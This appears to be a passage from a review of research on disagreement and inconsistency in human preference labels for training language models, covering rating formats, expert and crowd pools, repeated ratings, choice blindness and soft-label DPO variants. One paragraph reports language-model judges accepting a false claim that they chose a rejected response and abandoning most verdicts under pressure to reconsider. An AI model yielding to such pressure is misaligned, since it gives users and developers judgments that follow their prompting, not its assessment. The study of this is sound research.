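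These problems leave unproven the claim that task design matters more than the item. It is safer to conclude that, at least with two annotators, disagreement on a pair in one format is a poor guide to disagreement on it in another. Using both formats also did little to improve agreement. When the researchers pooled all four labels per pair, Krippendorff's alpha rose only from 0.44 to 0.45.

### When the format changes the reward model

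In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found a larger effect of format and also studied how it affects training. Thirteen crowdworkers rated responses one at a time and another 13 compared them in pairs, with four workers labelling each item. After the researchers merged the labels, the two formats gave different results on 59.4% of 500 pairs.

Most of these conflicts involve ties. On 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners on 14%, close to the 12% for individual students above, but weighted kappa between the formats, calculated from the published counts, is only about 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the students.

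Separate groups of people did the two tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks and its results differed on 58% of pairs. Another possible reason is that a single small model, Alpaca-7B, wrote all the responses, so many pairs were probably close in quality. Comparisons can produce winners even when an annotator sees almost no difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two sets of responses differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10. It still picked winners when it compared them, and often picked a different one when it repeated the comparison.

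To test the effect on training, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model chose the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. Annotators compared the chosen responses with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which they preferred the chosen response, with ties counting as half.

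When people compared the responses directly, Alpaca-7B's win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated each response separately, the win rate rose by 5 points with the ratings reward model and 4.3 points with the comparisons one, so the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. The researchers argue that each evaluation format favours models trained in that format, but the 0.7-point advantage for ratings is too small to count with 553 prompts. Developers usually use comparisons for both training and testing, so some of the improvement they measure may depend on using the same format for both.

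### Language models as annotators

Dsouza and Kovatchev also labelled their 720 pairs with eight language models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. Their main method inferred preferences from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, instead of asking the models for a judgment. They treated the response with lower perplexity as the preferred one and counted the fifth of pairs with the smallest perplexity gaps as ties.

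The models' labels agreed with each other far more than the students' did. Weighted kappa exceeded 0.8 for four of the five pairings of models tested and was 0.75 for the fifth. But three of the pairings matched a model with its own instruction-tuned version, and two models that share so much training are hardly independent annotators. Agreement between models and people was lower than agreement between people, although it rose with model size.

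The models also disagreed about different pairs than the students did. The overlap between the models' ambiguous pairs and the students' was below 0.07. It was low partly because models that rarely disagree have few ambiguous pairs. If two models disagreed on 2% of pairs and the students on 13%, the overlap could not exceed 0.27, even if the students also disagreed on all of the models' pairs. The correlation between the sizes of the models' and students' disagreements depends less on the threshold for ambiguity, and it was also very low, at about 0.1.

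When the researchers prompted four of the models to rate or compare responses in words, the results were worse. Three models' answers had correlations of 0.2 to 0.25 with the students' labels, and the smallest model's answers had no correlation with them.

These models were small even in early 2025, and newer ones seem to have trouble with the same material as people do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers sorted texts into categories for tasks taken from published papers. The workers' disagreement, roughly the chance that two of their labels differ, was 14 percentage points higher on the texts where language models agreed least than on those where they agreed most. This may not hold for preference labels, because sorting texts is a different task from choosing between responses. Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. In *LLMAdBench*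 (2026), which covers preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, a vote among eight language models predicted people's labels less well than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

### Experts and crowdworkers

An experimenter can also vary who labels the pairs. Yan and colleagues' figure of 70% agreement with experts comes from 209 pairs. The experts were highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training, and the other annotators came from the general public. Both groups judged whether the first response was better, the second was better, or they were equally good. They gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5% of pairs, or about nine. On roughly a quarter, one group chose a tie and the other a winner. Yan and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed among themselves, so it is unclear how much of the 30% disagreement between the groups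 is related to expertise.

Their 64% for AI annotators isn't comparable with this, because it comes from 85 pairs the team picked with a focus on cases where the two human groups had disagreed. On those pairs, GPT-4's labels matched the outsiders' 44% of the time.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines a much larger collection, all 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref. Two of the four annotators on each pair were ordinary crowdworkers and two were experts who had passed a screening. Jha compared the verdicts of these two pools. The two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so a pool often has no majority. The pools pick opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on the rule for breaking ties.

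In the main analysis, Jha avoids choosing a rule by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha repeated the analysis on 246 items from MT-Bench, where the two pools were the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited. These pools gave different verdicts on 30.5% of the items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

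These numbers are less alarming than they look, because even two pools with the same preferences would sometimes disagree. Suppose every annotator independently picks the worse response 18% of the time, and nobody calls a tie. When both pools are unanimous, they would then pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. The published labels allow a sharper test. Four annotators can split two–two in three ways, and only one sets the experts against the crowdworkers. If expertise makes no difference, about a third of all two–two splits should be of this kind. A much larger share would show that the pools have different preferences.

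Averaging hides most of these disagreements. Jha ranked the six models in each dataset by win rate, and the ranking was the same whichever pool supplied the labels. Changing the pool typically moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points, but most of the gaps between the six models in MultiPref were larger than that. Jha estimates that at least one model would change place in 28% of such six-model rankings, and in 86% of rankings with ten models in the same range of win rates. Jha also expects the choice of pool to affect reward models, because they learn from individual labels, but did not train one to test this.

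Jha tested three open-weight language models as judges, and all of them agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Yan and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-4, though their prompts included mathematics and logic, where experts are more likely to know the right answer. Swapping the order of the two responses had a much larger effect, reversing the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of items. The judges could have agreed more with the crowdworkers because the experts' labels were less consistent. Jha suggests instead that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data, but could not check this without a record of that data.

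## When the same person gives different answers

We don't know how often the students who labelled the 720 pairs would have changed their own answers. Showing people the same pairs again measures this directly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a person, includes a small test of this kind. Ten participants compared pairs of responses, then did so again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called a response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), not much above the 50% expected by chance. In the other 46 comparisons, they chose the same response again 34 times (74%).

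With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 57% to 78%. That range covers most of the published agreement rates between two different people, which run from 62% to 81%. A person who has a settled preference on every pair but picks the wrong response a fifth of the time would also match their own earlier choices 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If the result holds for other kinds of pairs, a good part of the disagreement between annotators could come from individual annotators being inconsistent.

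People's general views seem steadier. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had written a short statement two years earlier about how an AI model should behave. When they saw their statements again, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Their judgements of particular conversations were less consistent, even within one sitting. In each trial, participants talked to four models, scored each conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked the models. The highest-scoring model also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, against 25% by chance.

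### Four kinds of answer

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels are unstable because the annotator has no underlying preference. They start from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion, and later researchers suggested that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types.

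| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example, with one person's scores out of 100 | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask better questions; interpret with caution |
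| Measurement artifact | A fault in the process, such as misreading or confusion about the scale | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one | A model agreeing with a user's political opinion: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

A non-attitude and a constructed preference can produce the same scores, so Ghafouri and colleagues tell them apart by the content. If they can't think of any reason to prefer one standard greeting to another, they call the variation a non-attitude. The answer about West, by contrast, could seem balanced or evasive, and an annotator might think of one description the first time and the other the second.

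Repeating a question doesn't reveal every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it as emotionally supportive. If each applies their own reading every time, both will look consistent.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

The examples in the table come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). People from 75 countries talked to language models and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. Up to four models answered the first message. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two responses at each turn, and participants rated both.

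Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated the same thing more than once. They used a small language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.9. They called two ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent. In an appendix, they report that 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) were inconsistent at the same thresholds, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

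Most of the pairs behind the larger figure cannot be repeats. PRISM contains 27,172 prompts, of which 26,673 are unique, yet the appendix counts 26,582 pairs with identical prompts. Nearly all of these must be pairs of responses that the annotator saw side by side for a single prompt and was supposed to score differently. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs, which probably has the same flaw. Even the smaller count includes some legitimate differences, since only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs have the same response as well as the same prompt.

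In 44 of those 65 pairs, the response also came from the same model, and the two scores differ by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these pairs as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as measurement artifacts (9%) and one as a genuine but unsettled preference (2%). They had already excluded every repeat with a gap under 15 points, so the 57% is not an estimate of the share of all labels that are non-attitudes, as they acknowledge.

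The greeting is their main example. Taste probably doesn't explain why someone would score the same polite reply at 10, 50 and 100. But the 50 may not be a judgment, because Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at exactly 50 from people who had not moved the slider. Ghafouri and colleagues print nine of the 44 examples, and four of those nine include a score of exactly 50. Their definition of a measurement artifact covers an untouched slider, but they put three of these four cases in other categories.

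The paper describes the 44 pairs as ratings from different occasions, which is also doubtful. After the first turn, PRISM shows two responses from the same model together, and these can be identical. In one supposed non-attitude, the model tells the user that it was happy to give tips on investing, and the scores are 100 and 50. Such a specific reply almost certainly appeared twice on one screen, and the annotator may have moved one slider and ignored the other. The greeting is better evidence, because three copies from one model could not have appeared in a single turn. Even if the score of 50 is left out, the same person gave the greeting both 10 and 100.

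The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment. They coded each case for the kind of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria conflicted and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. They classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases, but none of the other 18. Generic or factual content was part of their profile of a non-attitude, so this result was close to guaranteed, though Ghafouri and colleagues take it as a sign that their types capture real distinctions. The average gap between scores barely differed between non-attitudes (36.5 points) and constructed preferences (33.1). One case classified as a non-attitude is an accurate answer about the rules of geocaching, which the annotator scored 89 and 15. Accuracy is a good reason for a high score, so the 15 may have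 been a slip.

### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has a cleaner design because all 100 participants rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and found seven pairs of related prompts, which gave 673 pairs of ratings. In 240 of these (35.7%), the ratings were at least 15 points apart.

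In four of the seven pairs, though, the two prompts are requests for noticeably different things. In one pair, the first prompt is about how a school records and shares grades, while the second is about what personal details it holds about its pupils. Annotators have good reason to rate such prompts differently. When Ghafouri and colleagues allowed for these differences, the share of strongly inconsistent ratings fell to 11.6%. These were 47 gaps of more than 30 points between ratings of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, and 31 cases where someone rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

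The largest gap is between one annotator's ratings of two requests for help with running a nuclear reactor dangerously, 100 for the first and 0 for the second. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the requests identical in substance, so they conclude that the annotator was reacting to the wording. The other annotators also saw some difference, since the average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7. The difference between the requests may have been deliberate. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each request, graded from benign to harmful, and kept at most two versions of any request. If both reactor prompts come from one such set, they were written to differ in harm, which could justify the 15-point gap between the averages but would hardly justify the annotator's gap of 100.

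Seven pairs are also too few to show how often wording matters in general, and a single researcher decided which of them were equivalent. A follow-up survey of 15 people adds little evidence. Two of them gave scores at least 15 points apart to prompts that differed only in wording.

### Carelessness and weak preferences

Careless annotators would produce many of the same patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording. But they don't give separate rates for those people, and variation by content also fits carelessness, because a bored annotator may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about politics. Carelessness therefore remains a possible explanation for the patterns in PRISM, but it wouldn't make the labels more useful, because a careless label is no better evidence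 of what people want than a non-attitude is.

Another objection is that the standard training formula, Bradley–Terry, already allows for people who waver. If someone prefers A to B 75% of the time, the formula represents this as a lead of about 1.1 points for A. Such formulas are called random-utility models because they treat each choice as a fixed preference plus random variation. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference, but they object that it doesn't distinguish constructed preferences from cases where the person has no preference or where the choice follows something irrelevant, such as wording or order.

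Labels do little harm when annotators have no preference. If annotators choose at random between two equally good greetings, their labels split about evenly and the reward model correctly learns to score the greetings equally. Collecting these labels wastes money, and with only one label per pair the model may pick up some accidental patterns, but the labels don't bias it in any consistent direction. If the two responses are identical, the label has no effect. In DPO, the two terms in the loss are equal, so the loss stays at log 2 and its gradient is zero.

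Inconsistent choices are more dangerous for training when they lean towards something irrelevant than when they vary at random. If people without a preference tend to pick the first response or the longer one, a model can learn that habit as though it were a preference, and collecting more labels will not remove the bias.

### Do inconsistent annotators judge harm more leniently?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that it does in PluriHarms. Here they used a different measure of inconsistency from the 15-point rule. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

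inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most annotators' average ratios were below 1. The half with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so developers couldn't screen for it with a questionnaire.

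To see the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. The paper's headline result is that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix gives a lower figure for panels of only consistent annotators, where the verdict changes on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%). With only inconsistent annotators, it changes on 11 (7.3%). These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. Removing a random half of the annotators would also flip the verdict on some borderline prompts, but the paper doesn't report how many.

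The ratio is a questionable measure of instability in this dataset. Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from benign to harmful, so someone who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious requests will give varied ratings within a theme. A strict annotator who rates almost everything about self-harm near 100 will vary less and look more consistent. Dividing by each person's overall variance corrects for how widely they use the scale, but not for ratings that bunch at the top in particular themes. Some of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore appear even if every annotator would give the same ratings when asked again.

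The finding shows that filtering by consistency can change the standard of harm as well as the amount of noise. A developer who filtered this way would end up with stricter labels and might mistake them for better ones. But even if the lenient annotators really are less stable, the strict ones aren't necessarily right. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, and they call it an open question whether one would be any better.

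### Swapping people's choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the response they had rejected.

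Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people caught none of theirs. Psychologists call this choice blindness. The original 2005 experiment used photographs of faces, and people noticed 13% of the swaps as they happened. One of Wu's participants had chosen a response explaining that the name "morning star" refers to Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

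Wu concludes that preference labels depend on how researchers ask for them, and suggests that enough unstable labels could weaken a reward model as much as the labels Wu deliberately reversed in a separate experiment. The swaps themselves are poor evidence of bad labels, because participants had already made their choices and the swaps didn't change those choices. Someone could have chosen for a good reason and then trusted the heading, skimmed the page or decided not to bother complaining. Some participants did notice more than they reported, since nine who had not objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

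The justifications are also evidence that the choices were not arbitrary. Language models sorted them by content, and Wu checked the results. Of the 200 justifications, 69 matched the response that the participant had originally chosen, 42 matched the substitute, 71 were too vague to trace, and in 18 the participant pointed out the swap. Where the content was traceable and the participant had not objected, 62% of the justifications matched the original choice, even though that response was no longer on the screen. Many participants apparently remembered what they had liked and wrote about that without reading the page closely.

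The experiment gives more reason to doubt people's written explanations of their choices than the choices themselves. In 42 cases, people defended a response they had rejected moments earlier. The reasons annotators wrote for HelpSteer2 may therefore be less reliable than they look. The same may be true of the 92% in *PRISM-X*, because people who accept a choice they didn't make might also accept a statement they didn't write.

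Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models, telling each that it had chosen the response it had in fact rejected. With their own reasoning still visible, nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when only a bare label was visible. Under open pressure to reconsider, the median model abandoned its choice 91.4% of the time, so a developer who asks a language-model judge to confirm its verdict should word the question neutrally.

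### Repeating pairs on purpose

Researchers would have to show people the same pairs again, without any deception, to find out whether their choices are arbitrary. If they are, the second choice would match the first about half the time. Wu leaves this test to future work, and the ten-person study is too small to answer the question.

A larger test would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator 5–8% of their items again, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session. At $0.50 per label, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. They also suggest giving less weight in training to annotators who often contradict themselves, and say that estimating a person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. That is enough to identify most people who click at random, but too few to detect small differences in consistency. An annotator whose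 true rate of self-agreement is 70% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats, so weights based on so few would partly reflect chance.

Pooling the repeats from all annotators gives a much more precise estimate. With 500 repeats, the overall self-agreement rate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. This rate would also help to separate random errors from divided opinion, which agreement between two people cannot do. Someone who makes random errors on a quarter of pairs will match their own earlier labels only 62.5% of the time, while someone with settled opinions will match them every time.

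## Training on real ratings with disagreement kept or removed

Few annotation projects show people the same pairs twice, so developers usually have to decide how to handle conflicting labels without knowing which ones are mistakes. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several options by training models on differently processed versions of the same human ratings. This let them control how much of the raters' natural disagreement remained in the training data.

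The researchers recruited people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. They removed about a quarter for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving suspiciously uniform answers, so the data should contain fewer careless ratings than raw crowdwork. The remaining 1,095 people each rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 items, each a prompt with a single response, with an average of 3.1 people rating each item.

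People disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but this counts any difference, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random among five options would disagree 96% of the time. The 85.3% figure therefore can't be compared with the 39% of pairs in MultiPref that were divergent. Krippendorff's alpha, a more informative measure, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity within the demographic groups studied.

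### How ratings became preference pairs

DPO needs pairs of responses, but nobody in this study compared two responses. According to the supplement, the chosen response is the one that participants rated higher on the quality in question, and the rejected response is the one they rated lower. For toxicity, "higher" must mean less toxic, since training made the models less toxic. The supplement doesn't give the number of pairs or specify whose ratings the researchers compared to form them.

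In most cases the researchers must have compared ratings from different people. They generated responses under five conditions, such as answering with empathy or as a believer in patriarchy, so a prompt could have up to five responses. Each participant rated five items drawn at random. Even if every prompt had all five responses in the pool, only about 2% of participants would have seen two responses to the same prompt. Comparing ratings from different people adds noise that direct comparisons don't have, because if a strict person rated response A and a lenient person rated response B, B could win even though both people would have preferred A.

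Ali and colleagues trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using versions without the usual safety training. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as yes or no. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85% of the time. The effects below are differences in average score, pooled across the seven models.

### Separate models for separate groups

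The first experiment trained separate models on ratings from different groups, with the same number of ratings from each.

| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Difference between the models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals, compared with conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White participants, compared with Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

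These are small effects. A difference of 0.049 in emotional awareness means that GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" for about five more responses in every hundred.

The paper also reports that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. Both figures are based on odds ratios. If half of the women gave a response at least a certain toxicity rating, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of the men did.

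Ali and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to differences in how the groups judge harm and emotional quality. That may be right, but the gap in average ratings can't fully explain them, because DPO uses only which of the two responses is rated higher. If one group rates everything half a point higher, its preference pairs stay the same.

The groups also rated different responses, which could explain some of the difference between the models. The 138 Black participants gave about 690 ratings of emotional awareness, so they covered at most 39% of the items, and an equally large set of ratings from White participants would mostly cover other items. The p-values don't account for this difference in items, because all seven models learned from the same samples. Training on random groups of the same size would show how much two models differ by chance.

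### Five points, three points or two

In the second experiment, the researchers converted the toxicity ratings to coarser scales. The three-point version merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", and the two-point version also dropped neutral ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with the three-point scale and 0.198 with the two-point scale.

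The paper's headline result is that five points work 22% better than two, an absolute gap of 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. The p-value of 0.0141 implies a 95% interval for this gap from roughly 0.01 to 0.08. The paper gives almost the same p-value, 0.0140, for the much smaller gap between five points and three, but calls that result marginal, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

Finer scales probably helped by producing more pairs. DPO doesn't use the size of the gap between two ratings, but it needs one to be higher than the other. If ratings were independent and spread evenly over the five points, two ratings would differ 80% of the time. After merging to three points they would differ 64% of the time, and only 32% of the original comparisons would still yield a pair on the two-point scale. Every participant used a five-point scale, so the experiment measures what developers lose by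 simplifying ratings after collecting them. It can't show whether people give better ratings on a five-point scale than on a coarser one.

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, using either DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. For GRPO, they used the rating levels directly by turning each rating into a reward between 0 and 1. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, but GRPO reduced it by only 0.020.

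### Five treatments of disagreement

The third experiment tests most directly whether to keep disagreement. The numbers of ratings in the table are calculated from the size of the dataset and the rate of disagreement.

| Treatment | Ratings available for making pairs | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each item and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
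| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only items with unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity 53% more than majority voting, an absolute difference of 0.084. They plot 95% intervals but don't give their values. They report that keeping every rating worked better than the majority, single-rater and unanimous treatments, and about as well as averaging.

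Keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as much training data as majority voting, and possibly more, depending on how the researchers combined ratings into pairs. More pairs usually mean more training steps, which could reduce toxicity further even if the extra ratings contained no new information. The researchers equalised the number of ratings in the group experiment, but they don't report doing so here. The unanimous treatment leaves the least data. If both responses in a pair needed unanimous ratings, and unanimity on one were unrelated to unanimity on the other, only about 2% of possible pairs would remain.

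Averaging helps to separate the two explanations. Like majority voting, it leaves one rating per item, but it still achieves 95% of the full effect. It probably produces fewer pairs than majority voting, because averages bunch in the middle of the scale and create ties. The amount of data is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between majority voting and keeping every rating.

But averaging also removes the disagreement. A response rated 1, 3 and 5 gets the same average as one rated 3 by all three raters. If each rating is a shared judgment plus random error, averaging three ratings cuts the error variance to a third. The success of averaging therefore fits the view that disagreement is noise at least as well as the view that it is a signal.

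Majority voting was also a weak baseline. With about three people per item and five options, often no two people agree, and the researchers broke ties at random. When only two people rated an item and they disagreed, the "majority" was one person's rating. This explains why majority voting did hardly better than using a single person's rating. The 53% would probably be smaller with more people per item or fewer options.

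The outcome measure also weakens the claim about diversity, because a lower toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini doesn't show that a model works better for people with minority views. Some participants didn't find the responses toxic, and a model that reflected their opinions might score worse. To test for inclusion, the researchers would have to ask people who had disagreed with the majority to judge the new models' responses.

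The topic is also narrow, because all the prompts concern gender. They come from collections designed to provoke harmful or biased answers, and an uncensored model wrote the responses. Ali and colleagues chose a single theme so that differences in topic would not obscure differences between people. Most developers agree that models should be less toxic, whereas much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 was about length and format, where developers have no obvious reason to push every model the same way.

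### Putting the split into the training target

Developers can also keep disagreement without adding training examples if they use soft labels, which give the training target as a probability instead of a single winner.

Suppose three annotators prefer A and one prefers B. Let h be the reward margin of A over B, and let ρ = σ(h) be the probability that the model currently gives to A. The developer has three choices:

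- Majority winner: loss = −log ρ
- All four votes: loss = −3 log ρ − log(1 − ρ)
- Soft label of 0.75: loss = −0.75 log ρ − 0.25 log(1 − ρ)

The second loss is four times the third, so the average gradient per vote is the same. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) also writes the DPO objective as a sum of log-probability terms multiplied by vote counts. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin towards A, with negative numbers indicating a push towards B.

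| Model's current probability for A | Majority winner | All four votes, average per vote | Soft label of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

With the majority winner, the push towards A never stops. With the other two targets, it stops at 75% and reverses beyond that.

Small differences remain in practice. If the developer doesn't divide by the number of votes, a pair with four votes counts four times as much as a pair with one. If the votes arrive in separate training steps, each step pushes fully towards one response, so training is less steady. Using one randomly chosen annotator's vote per pair also gives the same gradient on average, but each pair is then labelled only A or B, and a model that memorises its training pairs will move towards certainty.

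Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual label, so they were in effect already using soft labels. The same applies to Ali and colleagues' models. Conflicting ratings weaken the average training signal from a pair, so the large effect of keeping every rating must come from something else, such as having more pairs or ranking the responses within each pair more accurately.

A label of 0.75 can also mean different things. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several ways to obtain such a label, including averaging people's votes, asking a language model repeatedly and reading off the probabilities a model gives each answer. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) uses graded labels between 0 and 1 for verdicts weaker than a clear win. But one person's mild preference for A is not evidence that a quarter of people prefer B. *Beyond Binary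 Preferences* (2026) calls it a heuristic to treat rating levels as probabilities, and instead learns the thresholds on the reward margin that separate the levels.

### An early test with simulated votes

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested soft labels in DPO and proposed an alternative called GDPO. It replaces the probability of the winning response with a weighted geometric average of the probabilities of both responses, and does the same for the loser with the weights swapped. If p is the soft label for A, the loss simplifies to

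L = −log σ((2p − 1) h)

For a 3-to-1 vote, 2p − 1 is 0.5, so the margin counts half as much as in ordinary DPO. For an even split it is 0, and the pair has no effect on training. GDPO gives disputed pairs less weight, but it pushes the model towards the majority's choice without limit, rather than stopping when the model's probability matches the vote. In the 3-to-1 case, the push towards A is still 0.18 when the model gives A a probability of 75%, and 0.13 at 90%.

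The researchers tuned PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on summaries, chat responses and everyday plans. The soft labels came from the probabilities that the larger PaLM 2-L gave to each answer. Most labels in the popular datasets were above 0.95, so the researchers built new pairs in which the better answer was less obvious. They derived the single-winner labels from the same probabilities, so that the methods differed only in how they used PaLM 2-L's judgments.

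The table gives win rates against responses from PaLM 2-L. "Soft target" is DPO with the loss for soft labels above.

| Data | DPO, single winner | Soft target | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, more low-confidence pairs | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |
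| Plans, only labels below 0.8 | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

The soft target did worse than a single winner on five of the six datasets, and worst where most labels were uncertain. The researchers attribute this to a difference between predicting preferences accurately and writing good responses. On new pairs of plans, the soft target was the most accurate on average at predicting which one PaLM 2-L would prefer. But a model gets the highest win rate by always writing the response most people prefer, because if it sometimes wrote one that only a quarter of people prefer, it would lose those comparisons.

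PaLM 2-L labelled the training pairs, wrote the rival responses and judged the results, so the test provides little evidence about people. The soft labels record one model's uncertainty. The researchers left testing with human votes to future work.

### Real votes

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, used vote counts from Reddit. They also adjusted the target for the number of votes:

p = (v_A + c) / (v_A + v_B + 2c)

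Here v_A and v_B are the votes for each response, and c is a positive number that pulls the target towards 0.5 when votes are few. With c = 1, a 3-to-1 vote gives 0.67 instead of 0.75, while a 101-to-9 vote gives 0.91. This adjustment makes sense for small panels because four people will split 3-to-1 half of the time even when opinion is evenly divided.

As a control, the comparison includes a version of DPO that gives every pair the same soft label regardless of the votes (a form of label smoothing). This shows whether using the votes improves results beyond what less extreme targets achieve alone. The table gives win rates against the untuned starting model on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The reported standard deviations are about 1.5 points.

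| Target | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single winner | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| 0.7 for every pair | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Set by the votes | 57.1% | 55.4% |

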